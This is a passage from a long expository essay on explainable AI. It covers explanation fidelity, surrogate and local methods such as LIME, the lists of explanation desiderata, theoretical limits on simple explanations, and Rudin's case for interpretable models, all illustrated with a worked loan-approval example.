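# Explanation Fidelity and Its Trade-off with Trust, Usefulness and Adaptability in Explainable AI

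## Approximate explanations and the lists of what explanations should achieve

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It typically studies machine-learning models, programs that have learned from many examples how to turn an input (the details of a loan application, a chest X-ray) into an output (approve, pneumonia). The models that predict best are often black boxes, meaning they have so many interacting parts that nobody can follow them. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of aspects of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand.

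Many explanations of black-box models are much simpler than the models themselves, so they tend to get some cases wrong. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does (many papers call it faithfulness, and some call it correctness). People also want explanations to help users trust a system, to help with some task, and to suit audiences as different as a bank's customers and its regulator. Researchers call all of these goals desiderata and have been listing them since the early 1990s. The goals can conflict. For example, a bank might prefer a one-line explanation that is wrong about one applicant in eight to a longer one that is always right, because customers understand and trust the short one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what fidelity is, what the other desiderata are, and whether any of them can make up for lower fidelity.

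### Post hoc explanations and surrogate models

One way to make a system explainable is to build an inherently interpretable model, such as a short checklist or a small decision tree, which people can read directly. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) point out in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* that such a model provides fidelity by design, because people read the model itself. This works only while the model stays small. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

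The other way is to leave the black box as it is and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for the finished model. This appeals to developers because they give up no predictive performance. Post hoc explanations include heatmaps over images, lists of input features with importance scores, small sets of similar past cases, and paragraphs of generated text.

Approximation is easiest to see in a surrogate model. To make one, an analyst feeds many inputs to the black box, records its output for each, and fits a simple model (a short decision tree, say) to those outputs. The fitting does not use real outcomes, such as whether people repaid a loan or recovered from an illness, so the tree learns only to imitate the black box. People then read the tree instead of the black box.

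A global surrogate explains the whole model, while a local one explains a single decision or a small region of similar inputs and may be false everywhere else. The best-known local method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. It fits a separate linear model, using only a few features, to the black box's behaviour close to one input. Markus and colleagues note that a global explanation applied to a single case will be less accurate there than a local one. The local explanation, however, applies to fewer inputs. Lipton gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier and may look very different after a single pixel changes.

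### A loan model with eight kinds of applicant

To make the definitions exact, suppose a bank's model uses three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether she has a steady job, existing debt, and a long credit history. All eight combinations are equally common. The model approves only applicants who have a job and either no debt or a long history. Two simpler rules are candidate explanations of the model. The job rule is "approve if job", and the no-debt rule is "approve if job and no debt".

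| Job | Debt | Long history | Model | Job rule | No-debt rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | no | no | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | **refuse** |
| yes | yes | no | refuse | **approve** | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | refuse | refuse |
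| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |

When an explanation makes its own predictions, as these rules do, its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the model. Each rule disagrees with the model in one row (in bold), so each has a fidelity of 7/8, or 87.5%. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) give a general form, which averages L(f(x), E(x)) over all inputs of interest. Here f(x) is the model's output on input x, E(x) is the explanation's output, and L is a loss, meaning any measure of how far apart two outputs are. If the loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, the average for each rule is 1/8, and fidelity is 1 minus that average. Subhash and colleagues note that any two functions can be compared this way.

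The formula depends on two choices, the set of inputs and the loss. If applicants with a job, debt and a short history made up 30% of the bank's real customers, the job rule's fidelity would fall to 70%, even with the rule unchanged. The choice of loss matters because the two rules make different errors. The job rule matches the model on all three kinds of applicant the model approves and on four of the five it refuses. The no-debt rule matches the model on all five kinds it refuses but on only two of the three it approves. A single agreement score treats these errors as the same. For many purposes they differ, so Subhash and colleagues suggest separate false-positive and false-negative rates where the direction of the error matters.

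Which rule the bank uses matters to the applicant in the fourth row, who has a job, debt and a short history, and whom the model refuses. The job rule can't explain the refusal, because it predicts that she gets the loan. The no-debt rule predicts the refusal and gives part of the reason, which is that her debt counted against her. But it omits that a long history would have made up for the debt, so she wouldn't learn from it that she could get the loan by waiting as well as by paying off what she owes. Two explanations with the same fidelity can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to a given person, and reporting that a surrogate "agrees with the model 87.5% of the time" doesn't show which of them the bank is using.

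The same applicant illustrates the benefit and the limit of a local explanation. Credit history alone determines the model's decision for people with a job and debt, but has no effect on it for people with a job and no debt. Each statement is exactly true of the model in its own region, but a customer who applied it to the other region would be wrong.

Agreement scores of this kind require an explanation that can be used to predict the model's output. A list of important features cannot be used this way, so for lists and heatmaps researchers blank out the features named as important and check whether the model's output changes. Subhash and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the value used to replace a blanked-out feature, so fidelity scores for feature lists depend on an extra assumption that the loan table does not need.

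### What fidelity gets confused with

Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers. The statement "the model refuses everyone without a job" is true of every applicant it covers, but it covers only four of the eight, so it has perfect correctness and middling completeness. Nauta and colleagues distinguish the two with phrases from the courtroom oath, calling correctness "nothing but the truth" and completeness "the whole truth". Usage varies. Markus and colleagues treat completeness as a component of fidelity, alongside soundness, which is how true the explanation's statements are. Nauta and colleagues classify the agreement between a surrogate's predictions and the model's as completeness of outputs, so under their scheme the 7/8 in the loan example is partly a completeness score. A reader comparing fidelity figures from two papers has to check that both measure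 the same quantity.

Fidelity is also separate from the model's own accuracy. Suppose every applicant with a job would repay. The job rule would then predict repayment correctly for all of them, while the model would be wrong each time it turned down someone with a job, debt and a short history. The rule would still misdescribe the model's decisions about exactly the same people as before, because fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches the model's decisions, whether or not those decisions are correct.

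Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. Lipton recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. A faithful explanation of the model would have had to include "asthma lowers the risk", which a doctor would reasonably have found absurd. Lipton also describes a system in which one model plays a game and a second explains its strategy in words, having been trained to produce explanations like those human players had given. These explanations may be plausible but have little to do with how the first model chose its moves.

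Judging whether an explanation seems sensible cannot show whether an odd-looking one comes from a bad explanation method or from a good method applied to a bad model. Nauta and colleagues cite a finding by Adebayo and others that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that does not depend on the classifier. Viewers who see the outline of a bird highlighted may well take it as the reason the classifier answered "bird". Tests on users have a related weakness because people tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, which makes it harder to infer an explanation's quality from users' approval.

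An explanation can match all of a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. Suppose the loan model gives two points for a job, one for having no debt and one for a long history, and approves applicants who score at least three. The written rule "job, and either no debt or a long history" matches it in all eight rows, for a fidelity of 100%, but the model adds points instead of applying "and" and "or". If the bank lowers the threshold to two points, the points scheme implies that a job alone is now enough, and so is having no debt together with a long history, but nobody could work that out from the written rule.

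Researchers are inconsistent about which of these they mean. Subhash and colleagues describe fidelity as capturing the model's "true underlying decision-making process", but for surrogates they measure it by comparing outputs. Nauta and colleagues observe that a global surrogate learns to give the same predictions as the model without regard to the model's internal reasoning. A high agreement score is good evidence of what the model will do on similar inputs, but much weaker evidence of how the model does it.

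### Lists of desiderata since 1991

The first lists concerned expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that reasoned from handwritten rules and facts. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) set out nine requirements: fidelity, knowledge from multiple sources, naturalness, responsiveness, flexibility, sensitivity, extensibility, portability and adaptive capabilities. They put fidelity first, arguing that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning "in order to be trusted". They therefore ruled out text that a programmer had written in advance, since it would stay the same when the program changed. The system had to compose each explanation from the same knowledge it used to solve problems. Several of the other requirements concern what would now be called adaptability, the capacity of an explanation or method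 to be fitted to different audiences, questions and models. Flexibility meant having more than one way to answer a question, sensitivity meant taking account of what the user knows and wants, and adaptive capabilities meant learning new strategies from experience with users.

*Explanation in Second Generation Expert Systems* (Swartout and Moore, 1993) lists five desiderata for explanation: fidelity, understandability, sufficiency (the system holds enough knowledge to answer the questions people ask), low construction overhead and efficiency. Fidelity and understandability already conflicted, because builders of early expert systems had found that printing a program's chain of reasoning did little to help users follow it. Unlike those programs, a neural network contains no reasoning in text form that can be printed, so the fidelity of explanations changed from an engineering requirement into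 something researchers have to estimate.

Lipton's 2016 survey of the machine-learning literature lists five desiderata: trust, causality (hints about what causes what in the world), transferability (the model will keep working when conditions change), informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. Unlike the items in earlier lists, these are reasons for wanting an explanation rather than properties of one. Lipton argues that people ask for explanations when the score a model was built to maximise leaves out something they care about. He is especially critical of trust as a goal. If trust means confidence that a model performs well, sufficient accuracy should be enough to justify it, and explanations would serve no purpose. Trust could also mean feeling at ease, but a person might feel at ease with a model they understand even if that understanding has no use. He also warns that developers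 who tune post hoc explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave explanations a more specific purpose, to help people check whether a system meets other desiderata, such as fairness, privacy, robustness and trust. This purpose requires fairly high fidelity. For example, an auditor cannot use the job rule to check whether the bank's model treats indebted applicants reasonably, because the rule does not mention debt.

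In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) extracted 29 desiderata from more than 100 publications and assigned each to the people most likely to hold it: users, developers, regulators, those who deploy a system and those affected by it. The list includes trust, usefulness, accountability, satisfaction, safety and legal compliance. It omits fidelity because it records what people hope to get out of explanations. There was little evidence that explanations provide these benefits. Of the 78 publications Langer and colleagues list for trust, 67 asserted that explanations help without testing it. Of the 11 that tested it, two found supporting evidence, three found mixed results and six were inconclusive. For usefulness, six of the eight publications had no test.

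Nauta and colleagues went back to properties. They reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method of explanation, found that a third of them offered only hand-picked examples as evidence, and proposed twelve qualities to evaluate, all beginning with "co". Six concern content:

- correctness, which is fidelity;
- completeness;
- consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations);
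- continuity (similar inputs get similar ones);
- contrastivity (the explanation answers "why not?" and "what if?");
- covariate complexity (it uses concepts people understand).

Compactness (the explanation's size), composition (its format) and confidence (whether it includes information about its certainty) concern presentation. The remaining three properties, context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (agreement with what the user already believes, also called plausibility) and controllability, involve the user.

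Fresz and colleagues added five more from legal practice in 2024, for a total of seventeen. In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025) describe the additions: computations (whether the system can produce the explanation in practical time), consilience (whether several methods should support each other), counterability (whether the person affected can object), constancy (whether someone can store the explanation) and coverage (whether it is local or global). They then cut the seventeen down to six that a non-specialist could use to choose a method under the European Union's AI Act: faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness, verifiability, actionability and scalability. They merged some items, so faithfulness covers completeness and confidence as well as correctness, and intuitiveness includes compactness. They dropped consilience and counterability because,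 in their view, these describe the system as a whole more than the explanation method.

### Sorting the lists

As that last remark suggests, the trouble with most of these lists is that they mix different kinds of goals. Compactness is a property of an explanation that anyone can check by counting, whereas trust is a state of a person, and accountability is an arrangement among people and organisations that no explanation could have by itself. Listing them together encourages readers to treat them all as properties of an explanation that can be adjusted in the same way.

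*Interpretable Deep Learning*, a 2021 survey, makes a rough first attempt at separating properties that concern human understanding (informativeness, plausibility, satisfaction) from standards for the model (fairness, privacy) and evaluations of the whole system (accountability). It also groups trust with fidelity and robustness, treating all three as near-synonyms for an algorithm's trustworthiness. This is a common mistake, because trust belongs to the person doing the trusting, and people can trust an algorithm that doesn't deserve it.

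*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (Zhang, Wang and Hermanns, 2026) collects about fifty desiderata and classifies them more finely, along three axes. The first, target, is what a desideratum constrains: the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, people, or institutions. The second, functional role, is why anyone wants it, which can be epistemic (it yields knowledge), action-guiding, protective, psychological or normative. The third, mode of justification, is how it is justified. Some desiderata rest on measurement or proof, some are instrumental (good as a means to something else), some are ethical or social commitments, and some, such as legal compliance, govern how far other requirements apply.

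The lists mix requirements that apply to different targets. Fidelity applies to the explanation method. Complexity, the counterpart of compactness, applies to the explanation itself, where brevity is valued only as a means to other goals. Trust applies to people, and Zhang and colleagues give it two roles, a psychological one in shaping users' attitudes and a normative one in making it legitimate to put a system into use. Accountability applies to institutions.

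Their vocabulary includes usefulness, explained as task utility, but they do not classify it. The closest term is effectiveness, which they classify in one worked example as centred on people, action-guiding and instrumental, and usefulness seems to belong in the same category. Adaptability is not in the vocabulary. By the same tests it looks like a property of the explanation method, as it was for Moore and Paris. The case for it is instrumental, because a method that can address both a loan officer and a customer gives each of them something they can understand or use. So trust and usefulness are effects on people, while adaptability is a property whose value depends on such effects.

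These placements are matters of judgement. Zhang and colleagues reached theirs through discussion between computer scientists and philosophers, and they acknowledge that other decompositions may also be valid and that no large empirical study has tested this one. Most alternatives would still separate the properties of an explanation from its effects on people, which is the distinction that matters most here.

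It also changes what a trade-off involves. Fidelity and compactness are both measurable properties of an explanation, whereas trust is an effect the explanation is hoped to have. Measuring the explanation is therefore not enough to justify giving up fidelity for trust. That takes evidence that the less faithful explanation produces trust, and that the trust is still worth having when a partly false explanation produced it. Whether an explanation succeeds depends heavily on how trust is defined. Both Langer and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues define the desideratum of trust as calibrating appropriate trust in a system. Under that definition, the job rule does badly if it reassures customers by concealing how the model treats debt. If trust means only feeling at ease, the same rule might do very well.

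The bank can publish the full rule, or it can publish "approve if job", which is shorter and more familiar but false for one of the eight kinds of applicant. Suppose customers trust the short version more and find it easier to use. It remains an open question whether these benefits can justify the loss of fidelity, and what the bank would owe to an applicant with a job, a debt and a short history, for whom the published explanation is wrong.

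## Why a simpler explanation loses fidelity, and how much

The bank's one-line rule, "approve if job", is wrong about one in eight kinds of applicant, and no other rule that uses a single fact about the applicant does better. To remove the error, the bank has to publish a longer rule. Several researchers have tried to prove that simplifying a complex model always loses fidelity in this way, and to work out how much.

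### The price of fidelity in LIME

The local surrogate method LIME has such a cost written into its definition. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input x as the simple model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

f is the black box. The function π gives every other input z a weight that shrinks with its distance from x. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. L is infidelity. To estimate it, LIME makes altered copies of x (for a text, by deleting random words), runs the black box on each, and adds up the squared differences between the outputs of f and g, each multiplied by its copy's weight. Ω is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in a linear model.

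Because the formula adds the two terms, whoever chooses Ω decides how much an extra feature must reduce infidelity to be worth including. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) makes this explicit by multiplying the complexity term by a weight, λ. In the loan example, suppose infidelity is the share of the eight kinds of applicant that a rule gets wrong, and each feature adds λ to the total.

| Features used | A best rule | Least error | Error plus cost |
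|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | refuse everyone | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 1 | approve if job | 1/8 | 1/8 + λ |
| 2 | approve if job and no debt | 1/8 | 1/8 + 2λ |
| 3 | the full rule | 0 | 3λ |

The full rule has the lowest total when λ is below 1/16, the job rule when λ is between 1/16 and 1/4, and "refuse everyone" when λ is above 1/4. So the applicant with a job, debt and a short history gets a true explanation if the analyst sets λ to 0.05, but at 0.10 she gets one that implies the bank should have approved her. Neither the model nor the applicants determine which value of λ is right.

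In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of features at K by setting Ω to zero for up to K features and to infinity beyond that. The first K features therefore carry no penalty, and the next one is ruled out however much fidelity it would add. They suggested that K could be "as big as the user can handle", but kept it constant and left other values to future work. They also noted that a linear explanation may be unfaithful if the black box is highly non-linear even close to x, and proposed estimating the infidelity from the sampled copies and showing it to the user.

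### Anything simpler must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, asks what values the "least error" column would take for explanations of any form. Because counting features can't show whether a tree is simpler than a paragraph of text, he measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. This length depends only on the function's outputs, so a points scheme and a written rule that always give the same loan decisions have the same complexity.

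For any number k, Rao collects all functions with a complexity of at most k bits and defines ε(k) as the least error that any of them achieves as an explanation of the model f. This error can't rise as k grows, because a larger k only adds candidates. His main theorem is that any explanation simpler than f, by more than a fixed constant, must differ from f on at least one input. The proof is short:

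1. Suppose an explanation g is simpler than f but agrees with it on every input.
2. Then g and f are the same function.
3. The shortest program for g therefore also computes f.
4. So f is no more complex than g, which contradicts the first step.

The proof uses little beyond the definition of complexity, so the theorem is hard to dispute but doesn't show where the explanation is wrong, how often, or whether the error matters. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites it in passing before drawing the stronger conclusion stated in its title. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because Rao's theorem doesn't identify the inputs on which simple explanations fail.

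Rao also argues that extra complexity has diminishing returns, and takes this to support choosing the simplest explanation with an acceptable error. The loan example doesn't follow this pattern, since the first feature removes 2/8 of the error, the second removes nothing, and the third removes the last 1/8. Rao's result applies only above some threshold of complexity, which may be the complexity of the model itself, where the error is already zero. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, proved that the same kind of curve for strings of bits can take roughly any shape, within limits on how fast it can fall. A yes-or-no model with finitely many inputs is such a string (the loan model is 11100000). An analyst therefore can't assume that a short explanation has captured most of a model, or that one more feature would make little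 difference.

### Average error and the inputs that occur

Rao's general lower bound applies to the worst-case error. For a yes-or-no model, the worst-case error is 1 whether the explanation is wrong about one input or all of them. If the model outputs a probability, the bound is zero, because the explanation's output could differ from the model's by an arbitrarily small amount. In either case, the average error can be tiny. For example, if only one applicant in a million had a job, debt and a short history, the job rule would have a fidelity of 99.9999%.

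Rao's average-case theorem covers models whose answers are completely random. He concludes that an explanation of such a model will be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs unless it is almost as long as the full table of answers. This conclusion is too strong. His counting argument works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi's results imply that about 19% is enough to match any yes-or-no model on three quarters of its inputs. But with 30 yes-or-no features, the table has about a billion entries, and an explanation 19% as long would still be too long for anyone to read.

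A bigger problem with Rao's argument is that a simpler explanation can have zero average error if the inputs it gets wrong never occur. Suppose the bank's website turns away everyone with a job, debt and a short history before they can apply. The job rule then agrees with the model about every actual applicant, although it uses one feature and the model uses three. Rao claims that the average error must be above zero even in such cases. The proof replaces the model with a simpler one that agrees with it on the inputs that occur, then argues that this simpler model, plus corrections for the other inputs, would be an impossibly short description of the original. But the corrections may take up as many bits as the simplification saved, so there is no contradiction.

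A simpler explanation can therefore be perfectly faithful to the model in use, as long as the model keeps getting the same kinds of input. If the bank changes its website and the inputs change as a result, the job rule becomes wrong about some applicants, even though neither the rule nor the model has changed.

### Why more inputs make it harder

Rao estimates how long an explanation must be for a model with numerical inputs and outputs. He assumes the model is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes at a rate of at most s as the input changes. Suppose the model has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest acceptable error. The explanation divides the input space into cubes small enough that the model's output varies little within each one, and lists one output per cube. This takes on the order of (s/δ)^d · log(s/δ) bits.

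With s = 1 and δ = 0.05, Rao's construction needs 10 cubes for one input, 225 for two, and about 10¹⁵ for ten. Halving the acceptable error doubles the number of cubes for one input and multiplies it by 1,024 for ten. The length grows polynomially with the required accuracy when the number of inputs is fixed, but exponentially with the number of inputs.

These figures show how many bits are enough, which may be far more than a given model needs. Rao adds a lower bound meant to confirm the exponential growth for every Lipschitz model, but it can't hold for all of them, since a model that always gives the same output is Lipschitz and takes one number to describe. Even if the bound were right, it would require only about d · log₂(s/δ) bits, which is 43 in the ten-input example. The worst models do need exponentially many bits. One can build a function with a small bump in each cube, where each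 bump points up or down independently, and there are far more such functions than short explanations. How close real trained models come to this worst case is an empirical question.

Rao's more hopeful result is that the exponent depends on the number of dimensions the data actually occupy. If data with a thousand measurements per example always lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in practice in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*. They compressed recipes' many features into a few combined ones, then used logical rules to imitate neural networks that ranked the recipes by people's tastes. Even in the worst cases, the compression raised fidelity and cut computing time.

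### Local explanations

In the loan example, credit history alone settles the decision for applicants with a job and debt. The explanations for the other two groups, people with a job and no debt and people without a job, need no features because the model gives everyone in each group the same answer. Each local explanation is simpler than the full rule and perfectly faithful. But applicants still have to know that the groups depend on job and debt to tell which explanation applies to them, and the three explanations together with their groups make up the full rule.

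Rao proves that the best local explanation of a given length is never worse than the best global one, since it has fewer inputs to match. He also claims that its length grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size, which would make local explanations much shorter. His proof of this second claim works only when the neighbourhood is so small that the model's output barely changes within it. The explanation is then a single number, the model's output at x, which is faithful but gives no reasons. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao describes a short program that finds the right cube and returns its value, but he doesn't count the bits needed to store the values.

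Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, all fit a simple model to the black box near one input, and differ only in how they define "near" and how they measure error. They also proved, in a "no free lunch" theorem, that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the black box and the closest simple model of the permitted kind. A local explanation should therefore come with a description of the region it covers, but users rarely see one.

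The fit may be poor even inside the intended region. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) fitted local surrogates to a small neural network at 50 points where the network was almost undecided between two classes. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point being explained. Only about 4% of the sampled inputs fell that close, so they had little influence on the fit or the overall score. Undecided points are a hard test because the network's output tends to change quickly there, but they are also where people are most likely to want an explanation.

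Burger also found that about 73% of the altered inputs were physically impossible when two common methods were used to add random noise to census data. Some had negative capital gains, for instance. A surrogate fitted to such inputs uses some of its limited number of features to match the model's behaviour on impossible cases.

### Measured curves

Rao's curve gives the error of the best possible explanation of each length, but real methods don't always find that explanation. In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, White (2026) used five datasets to plot fidelity against the number of features for surrogates of classifiers that attach several labels to each item. Some surrogates became less faithful when they were allowed more features, which can't happen to the best possible explanation but easily happens when a method overfits its sample. White's method improved steadily, but White fitted and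 scored it on the same data, while scoring the rival surrogates on data that hadn't been used to fit them.

The results also show how much a surrogate's measured fidelity depends on the metric. White used AUC, which here is the chance that the surrogate gives a higher score to an item with the classifier's label than to one without it. On a genetics dataset, one classifier's surrogate had an AUC of 0.98, which looks nearly perfect, but the classifier had assigned only 36% of the labels that the surrogate assigned.

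A surrogate with a high fidelity score can also miss what makes the original model worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates matched their network closely but missed the small part of its behaviour that made it more accurate than simpler models. Several predicted real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

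### Bits, understanding and Rao's trilemma

Rao equates the mental effort of understanding an explanation with its length in bits, but the two can differ greatly. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible continuation to the end of the game is only a few pages long, so it is simple by Rao's measure. Yet no computer could finish running it, and reading it wouldn't help anyone see why a particular move is good. The effort also depends on background knowledge, since a cardiologist may need one word where a patient needs a page. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as cognitive effort, but found that the formulas in use all measure size in some way.

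Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, make the more careful assumption that shortness is necessary for an explanation to be understandable, but not sufficient. This is enough for an impossibility proof. They show that, up to small terms, the length of a completely faithful explanation plus the AI's average surprisal on the correct answers can't be less than the average complexity of those answers. A completely faithful explanation lets a reader reproduce the AI's probabilities and use them to encode the correct answer, which takes fewer bits the better the AI predicts. The explanation and the code together describe the answer in full, so they can't be shorter than its shortest description. If the answers are complex and the AI predicts them well, the explanation must therefore be long. The theorem covers only complete faithfulness, and Suzuki and Wang leave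 partial faithfulness, such as 99%, for future work.

Rao concludes from his theorem that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. He argues that unrestricted models can be arbitrarily complex, so some will exceed what a person can take in, and any explanation short enough for a person will then contain errors. This follows if one accepts bits as the measure. But his conclusion also requires the errors to be more than negligible, and for this he relies on the worst-case bound, which doesn't grow as the model becomes more complex. Greater capability also doesn't always require greater complexity, as the chess program shows.

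A regulator can't demand, for every possible model, a short explanation that is right about every possible input. It could still demand a stated error rate on a stated set of inputs, where that is achievable. Rao recommends rules of this kind that set the inputs, tolerable error and form of explanation separately for each purpose.

### When the conflict disappears

Han and colleagues show that a well-designed local method can recover the black box exactly if the black box is itself a simple model of the permitted kind. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that people should use such models instead of black boxes for high-stakes decisions, which would make the surrogate unnecessary.

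A large model may also compute a simple function. Random forests, for example, combine the votes of many decision trees, often hundreds. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to convert any random forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every input. If that tree is small, it is a readable explanation with 100% fidelity, but if it is too large to read, any smaller tree will lose some fidelity.

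*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) shows that, for any yes-or-no function and any set of simple tests, one of three things is true of the decision trees built from those tests. The trees can't approximate the function to every desired accuracy; they can, but with no general limit on how deep they must become as the required accuracy rises; or a fixed depth is enough for any accuracy short of perfection, whatever the distribution of the data. Even in the third case, the tree may still be too deep for anyone to read.

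## Whether a false explanation can give understanding

Many models have no short, exact equivalent. An organisation using one can either give people explanations that are sometimes false or replace the model with one that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for replacing it wherever a bad decision can do serious harm, as in bail, medicine and lending. Several philosophers disagree. They think a false explanation can help people understand a model, much as physicists explain how gases behave by pretending that molecules never interact.

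### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original.
2. Any other explanation is wrong about some inputs.
3. People can't trust an explanation that may be wrong, so they can't trust the black box it explains either.
4. Interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes.
5. People making high-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

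To illustrate the third premise, she takes an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. Someone who receives it can't tell whether their case is among the 10% where it is wrong.

An explanation can also match the model's predictions and still give the wrong reason for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores. Race had weight in the linear model even when age and criminal history were included, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a linear model can use race to make up for nonlinear effects it can't fit. She would call such models "summaries of predictions"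 instead of explanations.

### Testing the premises

The first two premises are true of explanations that predict the model's output for every input, but they overlook explanations that cover only some inputs. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, contrast surrogates with abductive explanations, which list just enough facts about a case to guarantee the model's output. For the loan applicant with a job, debt and a short history, those facts are her debt and short history, because the model refuses everyone who has both, with or without a job. That explanation is simpler than the model and never wrong, but it covers only two of the eight kinds of applicant. A simplified explanation can therefore be incomplete without being incorrect. For a large neural network, though, such explanations can take very long to compute and may be too long to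 read.

The third premise depends on whether anyone can tell where the errors are. The bank can run both the job rule and the model on an applicant and withhold the rule when the two disagree. But this check compares only outputs, so it wouldn't catch an explanation that cites race when the model uses criminal history. Rudin moves too quickly from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model, since a long record of correct predictions is some reason to trust a model that nobody can explain. She also allows that imperfect explanations can be useful. Researchers found that their network for reading chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the image, which describes the equipment and not the patient. Rudin writes that even a black box with an explanation would have exposed this.

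Her evidence for the fourth premise comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or income. On records from Broward County, Florida, a model made of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. COMPAS is a weak benchmark, because experts designed it without any standard machine-learning method. Other comparisons are stronger. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* describes a checklist for bail decisions that uses only a defendant's age and record of missing court dates. It did as well on 165,000 cases as random forests that used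 64 features.

Rudin argues that such results occur because limited data often leave many different models about equally accurate. She calls these models the Rashomon set and says a large set probably contains a model people can read, though finding it can be hard. Like LIME's formula, her group's method balances error against model size, but it measures error against real outcomes instead of a black box's outputs.

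All of these results date from 2018 or earlier. In Eshbaugh's 2025 experiments, some neural networks did predict better than linear models, though linear models are only one kind of readable model. An advantage in accuracy on test data can also disappear in use. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on images held back from training but lost about half their performance at new hospitals, because they had relied partly on markers showing the left and right sides of the body. A fair comparison of accuracy therefore needs data from places that supplied no training examples.

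The premise is weakest for images and text. Rudin describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from, but a deep network still determines which parts count as similar. Nobody has built a readable model that writes or translates nearly as well as a large language model.

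Rudin's conclusion is therefore convincing wherever an interpretable model performs as well as the black box. She suggests a law that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only make companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Where no good interpretable alternative exists, people still have to decide whether an imperfect explanation is worth having.

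### The rationalization objection and the ideal gas

In 2021, Babic and colleagues described post hoc explanations as "fool's gold" that leaves people with "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection and states it as follows:

1. The explanation model doesn't compute the same function as the black box.
2. It is imperfectly faithful to the black box.
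3. If both of these are true, the explanation probably doesn't give a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, such explanations don't give a significant degree of understanding.

If "function" means only the outputs, the second premise already implies the first. But elsewhere Fleisher describes the first premise as the complaint that the two models use different algorithms. That is a separate point, and much the same as the one Rudin makes about ProPublica's model.

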